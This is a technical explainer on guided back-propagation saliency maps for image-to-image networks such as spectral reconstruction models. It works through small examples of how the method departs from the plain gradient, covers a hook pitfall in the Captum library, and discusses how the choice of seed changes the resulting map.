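# Guided back-propagation saliency for image-to-image networks

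## Image-to-image networks and the gradient as an explanation

Guided back-propagation shows which pixels of an input image a neural network's output depends on. It is one of many attribution methods, which give each input value a number that measures its contribution to a chosen output value. These numbers form a saliency map when arranged in the shape of the input image. The method's designers introduced it in 2014 for networks that recognise objects, which take a photograph and return a list of scores. An image-to-image network returns another image, with one or more numbers at every pixel, such as a sharper photograph, a depth map, or, in spectral reconstruction, an estimate of the light in each of several dozen narrow wavelength bands.

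Guided back-propagation changes one step in the calculation of an ordinary gradient. Much of the difficulty of using it on an image-to-image network comes from the large number of outputs, which also makes the ordinary gradient difficult to use.

### What the networks compute

Both kinds of network rely on convolution. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across the image, and at each position it multiplies every weight by the value underneath and adds up the products. Dumoulin and Visin (2016) note in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* that, unlike in a general matrix multiplication, only a few input values contribute to each output value and the same weights are used at every location. A colour photograph has three channels (red, green and blue), so the layer applies a separate kernel to each and sums the results. Repeating this with new kernels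 gives as many output channels as the designer wants. A layer of 3 by 3 kernels that turns three channels into 64 has 1,728 weights, regardless of the photograph's size.

Convolution is a linear operation, so one can write it as a matrix. For a 3 by 3 kernel on a 4 by 4 image, Dumoulin and Visin flatten the image into 16 numbers and the result into four, which makes the convolution a 4 by 16 matrix C with nine kernel weights and seven zeros in each row. A stack of such layers alone would equal a single linear map. Designers therefore put a nonlinear function between them, most often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. A unit is called active when its input is positive.

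An image-to-image network has to keep track of where things are, unlike a classifier, which reduces the image to a few scores. The usual design is an encoder-decoder. *U-Net* (Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox, 2015) describes a widely copied one, built for marking out cells in microscope images. Its encoder repeats a block of two 3 by 3 convolutions, each with a ReLU, followed by max pooling, which keeps the largest of every four neighbouring values and so halves the width and height. The number of channels doubles each time. The decoder enlarges the image again and halves the channels. Enlarging can't restore the fine detail lost in pooling, so at every size the network also has skip connections, which copy the encoder's channels across and stack them on the decoder's. A last 1 by 1 convolution turns the 64 numbers at each pixel into one score per class.

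The original U-Net classifies every pixel. In a regression network, the last layer instead outputs the wanted quantities directly, and training penalises their distance from measured values. *Physically Plausible Spectral Reconstruction* (Lin and Finlayson, 2020) describes one such network, HSCNN-R, which maps patches of 50 by 50 pixels in three colours to patches of the same size in 31 bands. It consists of residual blocks, which add their input back to their output, and each block has two convolutions and one ReLU. The more recent *R2H-Diff* (Ding, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a U-Net with skip connections that refines its estimate over five passes. Its main blocks use SiLU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, instead of the ReLU, so a backward rule written for ReLUs has no direct counterpart there.

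### The gradient as a saliency map

The gradient of one output value is the list of its partial derivatives with respect to every input value. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, proposed to read it as a map of what matters to a classifier, and they argued from a case where the answer is plain. Suppose the score of a class is a linear function of the image I:

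S(I) = wᵀI + b

Then the size of each weight in w determines how strongly the corresponding pixel affects the score. A deep network is far from linear, but near an image I₀ its first-order Taylor expansion has the same form, with w now the derivative of S at I₀. The score is most sensitive to small changes in the pixels with the largest derivatives. For a network of convolutions, ReLUs and max pooling, the expansion is exact in a small region around I₀, which typically ends where a ReLU switches on or off or a different value becomes the maximum in a pooling window.

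Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute derivative among the three colour channels to get one number per pixel. They expected the bright pixels to lie on the object, and tested this in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge by drawing boxes around what the maps picked out, after a colour segmentation step. The boxes had a top-5 error of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, whose method used location annotations in training. That is respectable for a network trained only on image labels, but the evidence is limited, because finding the object differs from finding what the network used, and the segmentation helped to place the boxes. Even this check is unavailable for a network that returns a spectrum at every pixel, because it has no single object to find.

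Back-propagation, also used in training, computes all the derivatives in one sweep from output to input. It starts with the number 1 at the chosen output. At a convolution, it multiplies the signal by the transpose of C, which in the small example above carries four numbers back to sixteen. At max pooling, it sends the signal to the position that held the largest value. At a ReLU, it passes the signal unchanged if the unit was active and otherwise sets it to zero. Guided back-propagation adds the condition that the signal must be positive. *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2020) presents this extra condition as a response to noise in plain gradient maps.

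In *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) equivalently describe the gradient as a sum over all paths through the network from an input value to the output. Each path contributes the product of the weights and the nonlinearities' derivatives along it. An inactive ReLU has a derivative of zero, so it removes the contribution of every path that runs through it.

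### Sensitivity and share

A large derivative means that the output is sensitive to small changes in the pixel. It doesn't show how much of the output's present value the pixel accounts for. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example in which the capital after ten years is 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so any additional money should go into the second. But if the investor put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first accounts for 105,000 of the final 115,000 and the second for 10,000. (The paper prints the last figure as 1,000, which is inconsistent with its total.) The second investment therefore ranks higher by derivative and the first by contribution, and both rankings are correct. Ancona and colleagues call attribution by derivative local and attribution by contribution global.

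The same reversal can happen between pixels. Take a dark pixel with value 0.02 and derivative 2, and a bright one with value 0.6 and derivative 0.5. The output is four times as sensitive to the dark pixel, yet in a linear model that pixel contributes 0.04 and the bright one 0.3. These contributions are measured relative to a black image, the baseline. Against a mid-grey baseline of 0.5, they become −0.96 and 0.05, so the dark pixel's contribution is now larger in magnitude. The global question of how much each pixel contributes can therefore be answered only after choosing a baseline, which the local question of sensitivity doesn't require.

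Plain gradient saliency shows how strongly the output responds to a small change in each pixel, but taking absolute values hides whether brightening the pixel would raise or lower the output. This sensitivity can differ from how much the pixel contributed to the output, and the difference can be larger in a deep network, where the derivative may be close to zero for a feature that has already had its full effect. The output of guided back-propagation is not a derivative, so interpreting it as either sensitivity or contribution requires a separate argument.

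### The Jacobian

A user of a classifier generally wants to explain the score of the winning class, which is one of perhaps a thousand scores. In an image-to-image network, no single output value is the obvious one to explain. The gradients of all the output values, stacked as rows, form the Jacobian, which contains the derivative of every output value with respect to every input value.

A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels holds 786,432 values, and an output of the same width and height with 31 bands holds 8,126,464. The Jacobian has one entry for each pair of input and output values, about 6.4 trillion in total, or 25.6 terabytes at four bytes per entry. Each row is a saliency map, and viewing one row per second would take 94 days without a break. Another photograph would have a different Jacobian because it activates different ReLUs.

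A backward pass avoids building the table, at the price of returning very little of it. Write yᵢ for the output values and xⱼ for the input values, and start the pass with a weight vᵢ on each output value instead of a single 1. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, spell out what the chain rule then gives at input value j:

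Σᵢ vᵢ ∂yᵢ/∂xⱼ

The backward pass returns a weighted sum of the Jacobian's rows, and the weights vᵢ are called the seed. A seed that is 1 for one output value and 0 for the rest gives a single row, while a seed of 1 everywhere gives the sum of all eight million rows. In both cases the result is one image, the gradient of Σᵢ vᵢyᵢ, where yᵢ are the output values.

Many entries of the table are zero in a purely convolutional network. The receptive field of an output pixel is the set of input pixels that can affect it, and each 3 by 3 layer at full resolution widens it by one pixel on every side. Twenty such layers give a 41 by 41 square, so a row has at most 5,043 non-zero entries. The whole table can still have about 41 billion. Pooling widens the field much faster. In the network of Ding and colleagues, an attention step compares channels across the entire image, so any input pixel can affect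 any output pixel.

Influence is very uneven within the receptive field because a central pixel reaches the output by many more routes than a pixel at the edge. For n layers of k by k kernels with equal weights and no ReLUs, Luo and colleagues prove that the gradient has a Gaussian shape with a standard deviation of √(n(k² − 1)/12) pixels. For twenty 3 by 3 layers that is 3.7 pixels, so about 95% of the gradient along either axis falls within the middle 15 of the receptive field's 41 pixels. They extend the result to random weights and, with some simplifying assumptions, to ReLUs, and their experiments on untrained networks agree with it fairly well. Training tends to widen the region of strong influence, and skip connections narrow it. Even in an untrained network, the map for a single output pixel will usually show a bright spot around that pixel, so the spot by itself is poor evidence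 of what a trained network does.

### Spectral reconstruction and metamers

Spectral cameras can tell apart materials that look alike in a photograph, such as blood and red paint or living and plastic leaves. They are expensive, and most have to scan the scene, which is slow. Spectral reconstruction estimates the same information from a single colour image or another compressed measurement.

How a camera forms a colour is simple enough. Each of its three sensors has a sensitivity that varies with wavelength λ. The response ρₖ of sensor k is the sum over wavelengths of that sensitivity, sₖ, times the spectrum of the incoming light, r:

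ρₖ = Σ sₖ(λ) r(λ), for k = red, green, blue

The common data sets sample the spectrum every 10 nanometres from 400 to 700, so reconstruction must recover 31 unknowns from three equations. Lin and Finlayson explain that any spectrum splits into two parts, one that the camera's response determines completely and one that the camera cannot detect, because its weighted sum is zero for all three sensors. Colour scientists call the second part metameric black, and it can vary in 28 independent directions. Adding any amount of it to a spectrum, provided no band goes negative, produces a metamer, which is a different spectrum with the same camera response.

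Metamers, different spectra that produce nearly the same colour, cause large errors in practice for networks that reconstruct spectra from colour images. *Limitations of Data-Driven Spectral Reconstruction* (Fu, Souza and colleagues, 2024) shows a scene with a real and a fake red pepper, whose recorded colours at two sample points are (86, 21, 10) and (86, 21, 8). The measured spectra differ substantially at the red end, but a leading network predicted almost the same spectrum for both. Fu and colleagues then tested 17 networks on artificial metamers of a standard data set. Every network's average angle between predicted and true spectra was at most 0.148 radians on the ordinary images and at least 0.547 on the metamers. Artificial metamers are a harsh test, and Fu and colleagues accept that real ones are fairly rare in everyday scenes, but they do occur in measured data. *PHASE* (2025),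 a paper on reconstructing the spectra of human tissue, reports 92 pairs with nearly identical colours and spectra at least 8.91 degrees apart. The best method in its comparison had an error of 8.52 degrees.

Ding and colleagues point out that when one colour has several plausible spectra, a network trained on pixel-wise error tends towards their average. It can do better only if something else in the image narrows the choice. For example, skin has a characteristic spectrum, which a network could use if it detected the shape of a face. Lin and Finlayson find the idea of using such context attractive but note that deep networks beat much simpler methods by only a modest margin. Fu and colleagues doubt whether using context is desirable at all, since people mostly use spectral imaging when they can't tell what a scene is made of from its appearance.

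Compressed measurements spread the information differently. *Spectral imaging with deep learning* (Huang, Luo and colleagues, 2022) describes a coded-aperture camera in which light passes through a patterned mask, a prism or grating shifts each band sideways by a different amount, and each detector pixel adds up the light that lands on it. With 31 bands and a shift of one pixel per band, the light from one point in the scene falls across 31 detector pixels, so a sensible saliency map for one output pixel would be a streak.

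For colour photographs, the Jacobian can show that a network uses context. A method that treats each pixel alone has at most three non-zero entries in each row of its Jacobian, one for each colour channel at that pixel. Any other non-zero entry in a network's row means that the output depends on surrounding pixels. No map can separate metamers, because two scenes that produce the same photograph give the network the same input, and therefore the same output and Jacobian.

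## How guided back-propagation computes a map

Guided back-propagation (GBP) uses the same backward pass as the ordinary gradient and departs from it only at the ReLUs. Take one ReLU, and write z for the number it received in the forward pass and s for the signal that reaches it from the layer above in the backward pass. The plain gradient, the deconvnet rule and GBP differ only in when they let s through:

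| Rule | Signal passed to the layer below |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | s if z > 0, otherwise 0 |
| Deconvnet rule | s if s > 0, otherwise 0 |
| Guided back-propagation | s if z > 0 and s > 0, otherwise 0 |

Only the plain gradient passes −1 back through an active unit, and only the deconvnet rule passes +1 back through an inactive one. None of the three rules uses classes, so they all work for any single output number. Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016) note in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* that their software, which implements all three, can also handle regression networks such as those that predict depth.

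### From the deconvnet to guided back-propagation

The deconvnet rule comes from *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, in which Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tried to reconstruct the pattern in a photograph that had made a particular unit deep inside a classifier respond. They ran the photograph through the network, set every other activation in that unit's layer to zero, and sent the remaining one back to the pixels through a deconvnet, which applies the network's operations in reverse. At each layer, the deconvnet first undoes the pooling using "switches", a record of where each maximum was in the forward pass. It then sets negative values to zero and applies the layer's kernels, flipped vertically and horizontally.

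Zeiler and Fergus rectified the signal because activations are never negative after a ReLU, and they thought a valid reconstruction of a layer shouldn't be negative either. Their reason concerns reconstruction and has no bearing on how sensitive the output is to a pixel. But Simonyan and colleagues soon showed that Zeiler and Fergus's method differs from back-propagation only at the ReLU step, since convolving with a flipped kernel is the same as multiplying by the transposed matrix, and the switches route the signal through max pooling as the gradient does.

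The deconvnet maps were informative in some cases. They showed that one unit in the fifth layer was responding to grass in the background of the photographs that activated it most, which otherwise seemed to have little in common. Zeiler and Fergus also slid a grey square across three test photographs, and the activity of the strongest group of units fell sharply when the square covered the region highlighted in the map.

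This method could not work as designed on a network that Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) trained for *Striving for Simplicity*, because the network had no max pooling and therefore no switches to record. They were testing whether classifiers need max pooling, and had replaced it with convolutions whose kernel moves two pixels at a time, which also halves the width and height. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs, the best such network had an error of 9.08%, against 9.74% for its counterpart with pooling.

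The switches are the deconvnet's only source of information about the particular photograph, so without them the backward pass should show what a unit responds to in general. It did produce clear patterns for the first three layers of a network trained on ImageNet, but no sharp or recognisable structure for higher layers. Springenberg and colleagues explain that a unit high in the network responds to many different patterns, so no single picture can represent it, and the backward pass needs information about the particular photograph. In a network without pooling, the ReLUs provide that information, because a different set of them is active for each photograph. The plain gradient already uses it, and GBP adds the deconvnet's condition on the sign of the signal to stop signals from units that lower the activation being explained.

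Comparing the methods required switches, so they added 2 by 2 max pooling to the network after training it. GBP gave equally clear pictures with and without switches, while the deconvnet failed completely without them. Adding pooling after training might have put the deconvnet at a disadvantage, so they repeated the comparison on Caffenet, which was trained with max pooling from the start. GBP again gave the cleaner pictures.

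All of this evidence is visual, and the published comparisons cover only four photographs for each layer shown. Springenberg and colleagues did not measure whether changing the highlighted pixels would change the output. Grün and colleagues also found GBP the sharpest of the methods they compared on the classifier VGG-16, but Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2021), in *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks*, saw only a slight gain over the plain gradient on another classifier, ResNet34. Sharpness is weak evidence that a map is right, since *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) attributes it to partial recovery of the input image, caused by the backward rectification and the local connections of convolutional networks.

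Mahendran and Vedaldi, in *Salient deconvolutional networks*, separated the effects of the pooling and ReLU rules more systematically. They combined two ways of undoing max pooling (using switches, or placing the signal at the centre of each window) with four backward rules at the ReLU (the three in the table and one that passes the whole signal). On a photograph of a trilobite, the image's edges appeared only under the two rules that rectify the backward signal. Switches improved the result slightly. The guided rule without switches gave an arguably crisper result than the deconvnet with them, which supports the idea that the pattern of active ReLUs can replace the switches.

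### A worked example

A network with two inputs, three hidden units and one output is enough to show how the rules diverge:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₃ = ReLU(−x₁ + x₂)

y = 2h₁ − h₂ + h₃

Let x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1. The ReLUs receive 1, 3 and −1, so the hidden units are 1, 3 and 0, and the output y is 2 − 3 + 0 = −1. The backward pass starts with a seed of 1 on y, so the signals reaching the three ReLUs are the output weights 2, −1 and 1.

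| | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Map (x₁, x₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input to the ReLU, z | 1 | 3 | −1 | |
| Signal from above, s | 2 | −1 | 1 | |
| Passed by the plain gradient | 2 | −1 | 0 | (1, −3) |
| Passed by the deconvnet rule | 2 | 0 | 1 | (1, −1) |
| Passed by GBP | 2 | 0 | 0 | (2, −2) |

The last column comes from sending the signals back through the first layer's weights. The input x₁ enters the three units with weights 1, 1 and −1, and x₂ enters them with weights −1, 1 and 1. For the plain gradient, x₁ gets 2 × 1 + (−1) × 1 = 1 and x₂ gets 2 × (−1) + (−1) × 1 = −3. Under the deconvnet rule, the sums are 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1 and 2 × (−1) + 1 × 1 = −1. Under GBP, only h₁ passes a signal, so x₁ gets 2 × 1 = 2 and x₂ gets 2 × (−1) = −2.

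Changing each input slightly shows which map describes the network's behaviour. Raising x₁ from 2 to 2.1 changes the hidden units to 1.1, 3.1 and 0 and the output from −1 to −0.9, a change of 1 per unit of input. With x₁ back at 2, raising x₂ from 1 to 1.1 gives hidden units of 0.9, 3.1 and 0 and an output of −1.3, a change of −3 per unit. These rates match the plain gradient. If the GBP map were the derivative, the output would change by 0.2 and −0.2 for these two steps.

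The difference is the effect of h₂, which adds −1 to the derivative for each input. GBP drops this effect because h₂ has a negative output weight, even though h₂ is the most active hidden unit and y would be 2 without it, instead of below zero. The deconvnet rule also drops h₂, and it lets through the signal from h₃, which is inactive and has no effect on the output at this point. The deconvnet value for x₁ is correct only by coincidence, because the −1 it wrongly takes from h₃ equals the −1 it should have taken from h₂.

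### How to read the values

Springenberg and colleagues describe the result as an "imputed version" of the gradient, and Mahendran and Vedaldi note that only the plain gradient, among their eight combinations, has an immediate interpretation, as a derivative. But in a network with a single hidden layer, GBP computes exactly the gradient of a different function, one that omits every hidden unit with a negative output weight. In the example, that function is 2h₁ + h₃. A deeper network has no such fixed substitute, because the signal that reaches a lower ReLU depends on which of the ReLUs above it are active. GBP may therefore remove a unit for one photograph and keep it for another.

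The GBP map doesn't measure sensitivity, and it doesn't divide the output into shares either. In a network without constant terms, like this example, the derivatives multiplied by their inputs sum to the output: 1 × 2 + (−3) × 1 = −1. The same calculation with the GBP map gives 2 × 2 + (−2) × 1 = 2, which is the part of the output that comes from h₁.

GBP also gives an unexpected map for −y. The gradient of −y is (−1, 3), the gradient of y with its signs flipped. But under GBP, a seed of −1 sends −2, 1 and −1 to the hidden units, only h₂ passes its signal, and the map is (1, 1). In this small network, subtracting that map from the map for y gives the true gradient, (1, −3), but this generally fails in deeper networks. A map that covers only the units pushing the output up might be acceptable for a class score. It is harder to justify when the output is the amount of light in a wavelength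 band, because the units that lower the estimate are as much a part of it as those that raise it.

A GBP map can contain negative values, such as the −2 for x₂. Every signal that leaves the lowest ReLUs is zero or positive, but it then passes through the first convolution, whose kernels usually have weights of both signs. No ReLU follows to remove negative results. The −2 means that brightening x₂ would weaken h₁, a unit that supports the output.

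### Positive paths and positive sums

People often describe GBP as keeping only the paths through the network on which every link is positive. Joshi and Guerzhoy (2023) put this more carefully in *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks*: a pixel will be prominent only if some path connects it to the output along which all the ReLUs are active and all the partial derivatives are positive. They prefer GBP to the gradient because a photograph lacks many more features than it contains, so showing evidence that a feature is present is more useful than showing evidence that one is absent. They trained a network to tell which of four ways up a photograph was, and used GBP to look for the cues it relied on. In a correctly oriented indoor photograph, the map showed the outline of a light fixture. In an upside-down photograph that the network had classified as upright,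 the map showed the outline of a wine glass. They suggest the network had mistaken the glass for a light fixture, though they call such readings speculative.

The input x₂ in the worked example has no such path. Its link to h₁ is negative, h₂ has a negative link to the output, and h₃ is inactive. Yet its value of −2 is as large in magnitude as x₁'s. Joshi and Guerzhoy set negative derivatives to zero before moving to each lower layer. If this is also done at the input, the value at x₂ becomes zero and their statement is correct. A positive value at a pixel is a sum of weights, each multiplied by a signal that is zero or positive, so at least one positive weight must connect the pixel to an active unit that passed a positive signal. The same reasoning applies to that unit and to each next unit on the path, up to an output with a positive seed.

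A dark pixel in a GBP map may still have a positive path to the output, because GBP rectifies the total signal at each unit after adding together the paths above it. Suppose a hidden unit feeds two active units in the layer above with weights 3 and −2, and the output is the sum of those two units. The signal that reaches the hidden unit is 3 − 2 = 1, and GBP passes 1, whereas a rule that kept only positive links would pass 3. If the second weight is −4 instead, the total is −1 and GBP passes nothing, even though the path through the weight of 3 is positive from end to end. Negative links therefore affect a GBP map by weakening or erasing the positive paths they meet at a unit.

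### When the software returns something else

Deep learning software computes gradients automatically, so a programmer who wants a different rule at the ReLUs has to override the default. Captum, a library of attribution methods for the PyTorch framework, does this with hooks, which are functions that run during the backward pass and can replace the signal at a particular layer. It attaches a hook to every layer that belongs to PyTorch's ReLU class. For GBP, the hook takes the signal after the ordinary derivative has zeroed it at inactive units, then sets the remaining negative values to zero. For the deconvnet rule, the hook instead takes the signal arriving from the layer above, sets its negative values to zero, and returns the result.

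However, PyTorch also lets programmers call the ReLU as a function in the forward computation, without creating a layer for it. The network's predictions are the same, but Captum has no layer to attach a hook to. Its developers warn about this in the code, and they add in their FAQ that ReLU layers should be initialized in the module constructor, the code that sets up the network. If someone overlooks the warning, the calculation still finishes without an error, but Captum uses the plain gradient for every ReLU called as a function.

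If all the ReLUs are function calls, the map labelled as GBP is the ordinary gradient, which is (1, −3) for the small network above. If a network mixes ReLU modules and function calls, perhaps because its encoder and decoder came from different projects, the guided rule applies at the modules and the ordinary derivative at the function calls. Captum prints a message that it is setting hooks on ReLU activations even if there are none to hook, because it prints the message before looking for them. Other activations, such as SiLU, also keep their ordinary derivative, since they would need their own rules.

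In the forum thread *Guided backprop*, a PyTorch user wondered whether to reuse a single ReLU layer throughout the network and was unsure how to check that it worked as expected. A first test is to run the worked example, for which a correct program returns (2, −2), while one that only clips the ordinary gradient at the input returns (1, 0). For the real network, one can compare the number of hooks with the number of ReLUs in the forward pass. One can also subtract the ordinary gradient from the map. If the difference is zero everywhere in a deep network, the hooks almost certainly had no effect.

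Another approach is to replace the ReLU itself. Facebook Research's *Source code for torchray.attribution.guided_backprop* defines a ReLU function with the usual forward step and the guided rule as its backward step. It blocks the signal where the ReLU's input was negative, but lets a positive signal through where the input was exactly zero, which the definition in the table would block. Exact zeros are uncommon in most photographs, but a black border produces many of them if the convolutions have no constant terms.

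### From numbers to a picture

A map for a colour photograph has three signed numbers at each pixel, and most displays reduce them to one, which can make even a correctly computed map misleading. Suppose a pixel has the values 1 for red, −1 for green and 0 for blue. Under the plain gradient, these values would mean that the output responds to the difference between red and green. Averaging the channels gives 0, so the pixel looks irrelevant. Taking the largest absolute value, as Simonyan and colleagues did, gives 1 but hides the contrast between the two colours, which a network that estimates spectra may rely on.

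Taking absolute values in the worked example turns the GBP map into (2, 2) and the gradient into (1, 3). Setting negative values to zero turns them into (2, 0) and (1, 0), so the input with the greater influence on the output becomes zero in both maps. Many displays then rescale the result. The heat maps that Ayyar and colleagues describe run from blue at 0 to red at 1. If a signed map is rescaled to this range, its most negative pixel becomes blue. Adding a third input with no effect on the output would make the gradient (1, −3, 0), which rescales to (1, 0, 0.75). The third input is then close to red, and the most influential input is blue, which readers take to mean no relevance. A colour scale with a neutral shade fixed at zero avoids this and keeps the signs.

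Rescaling each map separately also means that brightness can't be compared between maps. Mahendran and Vedaldi, for example, passed the values through an S-shaped function scaled by an extreme quantile to make their pictures clearer in print. This does no harm when the aim is to see shapes, but in a network that reconstructs spectra, a map for one wavelength band whose largest value is 0.001 would look as bright as one for another band whose largest value is 1. Comparing the bands requires a common scale, and even then a GBP value twice as large need not mean twice the effect on the output.

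## Choosing which part of the output image to explain

Before computing a saliency map for an image-to-image network, the user has to choose a seed, the weights that reduce the output image to one number. This step is easy to overlook because software written for classifiers often chooses the seed automatically. Ebert-Uphoff and Hilburn (2020), in *Evaluation, Tuning and Interpretation of Neural Networks for Meteorological Applications*, note that if the user doesn't specify an output, such software explains the class the network predicted, which is usually sensible for a classifier. With an output image, it treats the pixel values as class probabilities and typically returns a meaningless map without warning.

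### Common seeds

| Number to explain | Seed | Question about the network |
|---|---|---|
| One band at one pixel | 1 at that value, 0 elsewhere | Which input pixels affect this estimate? |
| Sum over a region | 1 at every value in the region | What affects the region's total? |
| A whole band | 1 at every pixel of the band | What affects the total light estimated at this wavelength? |
| Difference between two bands at one pixel | 1 at the first, −1 at the second | What raises the first band relative to the second? |
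| Half the squared error against a reference | Predicted value minus reference value, everywhere | Which input pixels affect the error? |

The plain gradient is enough to answer these questions for small changes to the input. Guided back-propagation (GBP) starts from the same seeds, but its results are harder to interpret.

The most specific seed is a single output value. Ebert-Uphoff and Hilburn used this seed on GREMLIN, a network that estimates what a weather radar would show from three infrared satellite channels and a map of lightning. Each output pixel can depend on at most 48 by 48 input pixels. The gradient map for one output pixel showed that adding lightning nearby would raise the estimate most efficiently, and the maps for other satellite images were almost identical. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes shares of the output value back through the network, gave more varied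 maps. Where there was no lightning, they highlighted dense cloud and the edges of clouds. A precise seed therefore doesn't guarantee an informative gradient map, because the gradient still measures only local sensitivity.

Sums over a region are common in segmentation, where the network assigns a class to every pixel and so outlines the region itself. *Improved Segmentation of Polyps and Visual Explainability Analysis* (2025), for example, adds up the polyp scores of all pixels the network labelled as polyp. *Deep Unfolding Multi-modal Image Fusion Network via Attribution Analysis* (2025) gives the same formula for any set of pixels. A regression network provides no such outline, so the user has to draw one or set a threshold. The total can also hide effects that cancel within the region. If brightening an input pixel raises one output pixel by 1 and lowers its neighbour by 1, the total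 stays the same and the input pixel appears irrelevant.

Seeding the backward pass with the prediction error requires a measured reference, and the resulting map explains the error rather than the estimate. A perfect prediction makes the seed zero everywhere, so the map is blank however much the network relied on the input. Larger errors also get larger weights, so a few badly estimated pixels can dominate the map.

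### Why the sum of the whole output can be useless

Adding up the entire output looks like a neutral way to include every pixel. But suppose the network is a single linear convolution along one row of pixels:

yᵢ = −xᵢ₋₁ + 2xᵢ − xᵢ₊₁

The input x₅ enters y₄ with weight −1, y₅ with weight 2 and y₆ with weight −1, so its effect on the sum of all outputs is −1 + 2 − 1 = 0. The same holds for every other interior pixel, so the map is blank except near the ends of the row, even though every output depends on three inputs. With the blurring weights ¼, ½ and ¼, the gradient of the sum would be 1 at every interior pixel.

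In general, each kernel weight multiplies each interior input pixel exactly once, so the gradient of the summed output at that pixel equals the sum of the kernel's weights. Luo and colleagues' formula for the backward pass extends this to a stack of linear convolutions, where each layer multiplies a uniform signal by the sum of its weights and so leaves it uniform. With three colour channels, the result is three flat fields, possibly of different brightness. A seed that covers a large region also gives a flat gradient at input pixels that affect only outputs inside the region.

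A flat map is correct for the total of the output pixels, but it can't show how the network uses a pixel's surroundings, because it mixes each input pixel's effect on its own output position with its effects on all the others. ReLUs and max pooling make the map uneven because different units are active in different places. Any structure in the map's interior comes from those differences and can't show which output pixel an input pixel affected.

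### Guided maps do not add up

With GBP, summing several outputs and running one backward pass can give a different map from running a pass for each output and summing the maps. With the plain gradient, the two results are always the same. In the two-layer example from the previous section, the GBP map for y is (2, −2) and the map for −y is (1, 1), so the maps sum to (3, −1). Summing the outputs first gives a seed of zero and a map of (0, 0). The ordinary gradients of y and −y also sum to (0, 0), which is correct because y + (−y) is zero for every input.

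This happens because guided back-propagation rectifies the total signal at each hidden unit. If a unit raises one output pixel and lowers another, it appears in the first pixel's map but not the second's. When both pixels are in the same seed, the negative signal weakens or completely blocks the positive one. Multiplying the whole seed by a positive number is the only harmless change, since it multiplies the map by the same number.

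This also affects the difference between two bands. We can add a second output, y₂ = h₁ + h₂, to the example and treat y and y₂ as two bands at one pixel.

| | Plain gradient | GBP |
|---|---|---|
| Map for y | (1, −3) | (2, −2) |
| Map for y₂ | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| First map minus second map | (−1, −3) | (0, −2) |
| One pass for y − y₂ | (−1, −3) | (1, −1) |

A small increase in x₁ lowers y − y₂ by 1 per unit. The single GBP pass gives x₁ a value of 1, with the wrong sign, because it keeps h₁ and drops h₂, which lowers the difference more than h₁ raises it. Subtracting the two GBP maps gives 0. Neither value matches the actual effect of −1. Because the two methods give different results, a caption that reads "GBP for band 20 minus band 10" is ambiguous unless it states whether the subtraction came before or after the backward pass.

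### Explaining a dark pixel

With a seed of 1 on a dark output pixel, GBP favours the hidden units that brighten it, so the map shows what keeps the pixel from being darker. Users seldom want to know this. A seed of −1 selects the units that darken the pixel. In the example, this seed gives the map (1, 1), which means that raising either input would strengthen h₂, the unit that lowers y. The caption for a map made with a seed of −1 therefore needs to explain that positive values mark inputs that support darkness.

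A single plain gradient map covers both directions. *Do Segmentation Models Understand Vascular Structure?* (2025), a study of networks that find blood vessels in 3D scans, interprets positive derivatives as influence towards "vessel" and negative ones as influence towards "background". A GBP map can't be interpreted this way, because the negative values in its map for y contain no information about h₂, the unit that lowers y.

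A network that estimates light may end in a ReLU to prevent negative estimates. A seed of −1 then gives a blank map, because the last ReLU blocks the negative signal even if the pixel's estimate is above zero. If the estimate is exactly zero, the last ReLU is inactive and blocks a positive seed too. Luo and colleagues encountered this second problem with the plain gradient in their experiments on random ReLU networks, where the central output was often zero, which made the whole gradient zero. Placing the seed on the value that enters the last ReLU avoids both problems.

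### When the shape of the spectrum matters

Sometimes the user wants to explain the relation between several output values, such as the shape of a spectrum regardless of its brightness. Suppose a network predicts 0.6 and 0.2 for two bands at one pixel. Brightening both by 10% raises their difference from 0.40 to 0.44, although the shape is the same. A difference seed of (1, −1) therefore mixes shape with brightness. The seed (1, −3) removes the effect of this brightening because the changes of 0.06 and 0.02 cancel (0.06 − 3 × 0.02 = 0). It is the seed for the ratio of the two bands, up to a constant factor.

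*Attribution Through the Decoder* (Zaqy and Bent, 2026) studies this problem in networks that predict directions and rotations, such as where a person is looking. These networks output a few raw numbers, and a fixed final step, the decoder, turns them into the prediction, for example by scaling a vector to length 1. Saliency maps of the raw numbers can highlight inputs that change only the vector's length, which doesn't affect the prediction. Zaqy and Bent built synthetic images in which one half determined the direction and the other half only the length. The usual maps put up to 72% of their total saliency on the irrelevant half. The problem shrank as information about direction and length shared more of the network.

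Choosing a number that doesn't depend on length, like the ratio above, isn't enough. Zaqy and Bent prove that any fixed smooth number has at least two directions at which it is insensitive to small changes of direction. Their method runs one backward pass for each raw output, removes the part of the result that changes only the length, and ranks each location by the size of what remains. They tested the general version on a network whose six raw outputs are decoded into an object's orientation. Deleting the pixels the method ranked highest moved the prediction 14.1 degrees further, on average, than deleting those ranked highest using the sum of the six outputs. Using a single number unaffected by the information the decoder discards was barely better than using the sum, and 13.8 degrees worse than their method.

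The gains were less consistent in other tests, and these networks have only a few outputs. Still, the argument applies to spectra. A spectrum of 31 bands can change shape in 30 independent directions, and one seed covers only one of them. Covering them all takes about 31 backward passes for every output pixel. The method also relies on being able to add and subtract derivatives of different outputs, so replacing them with GBP maps would remove its justification.

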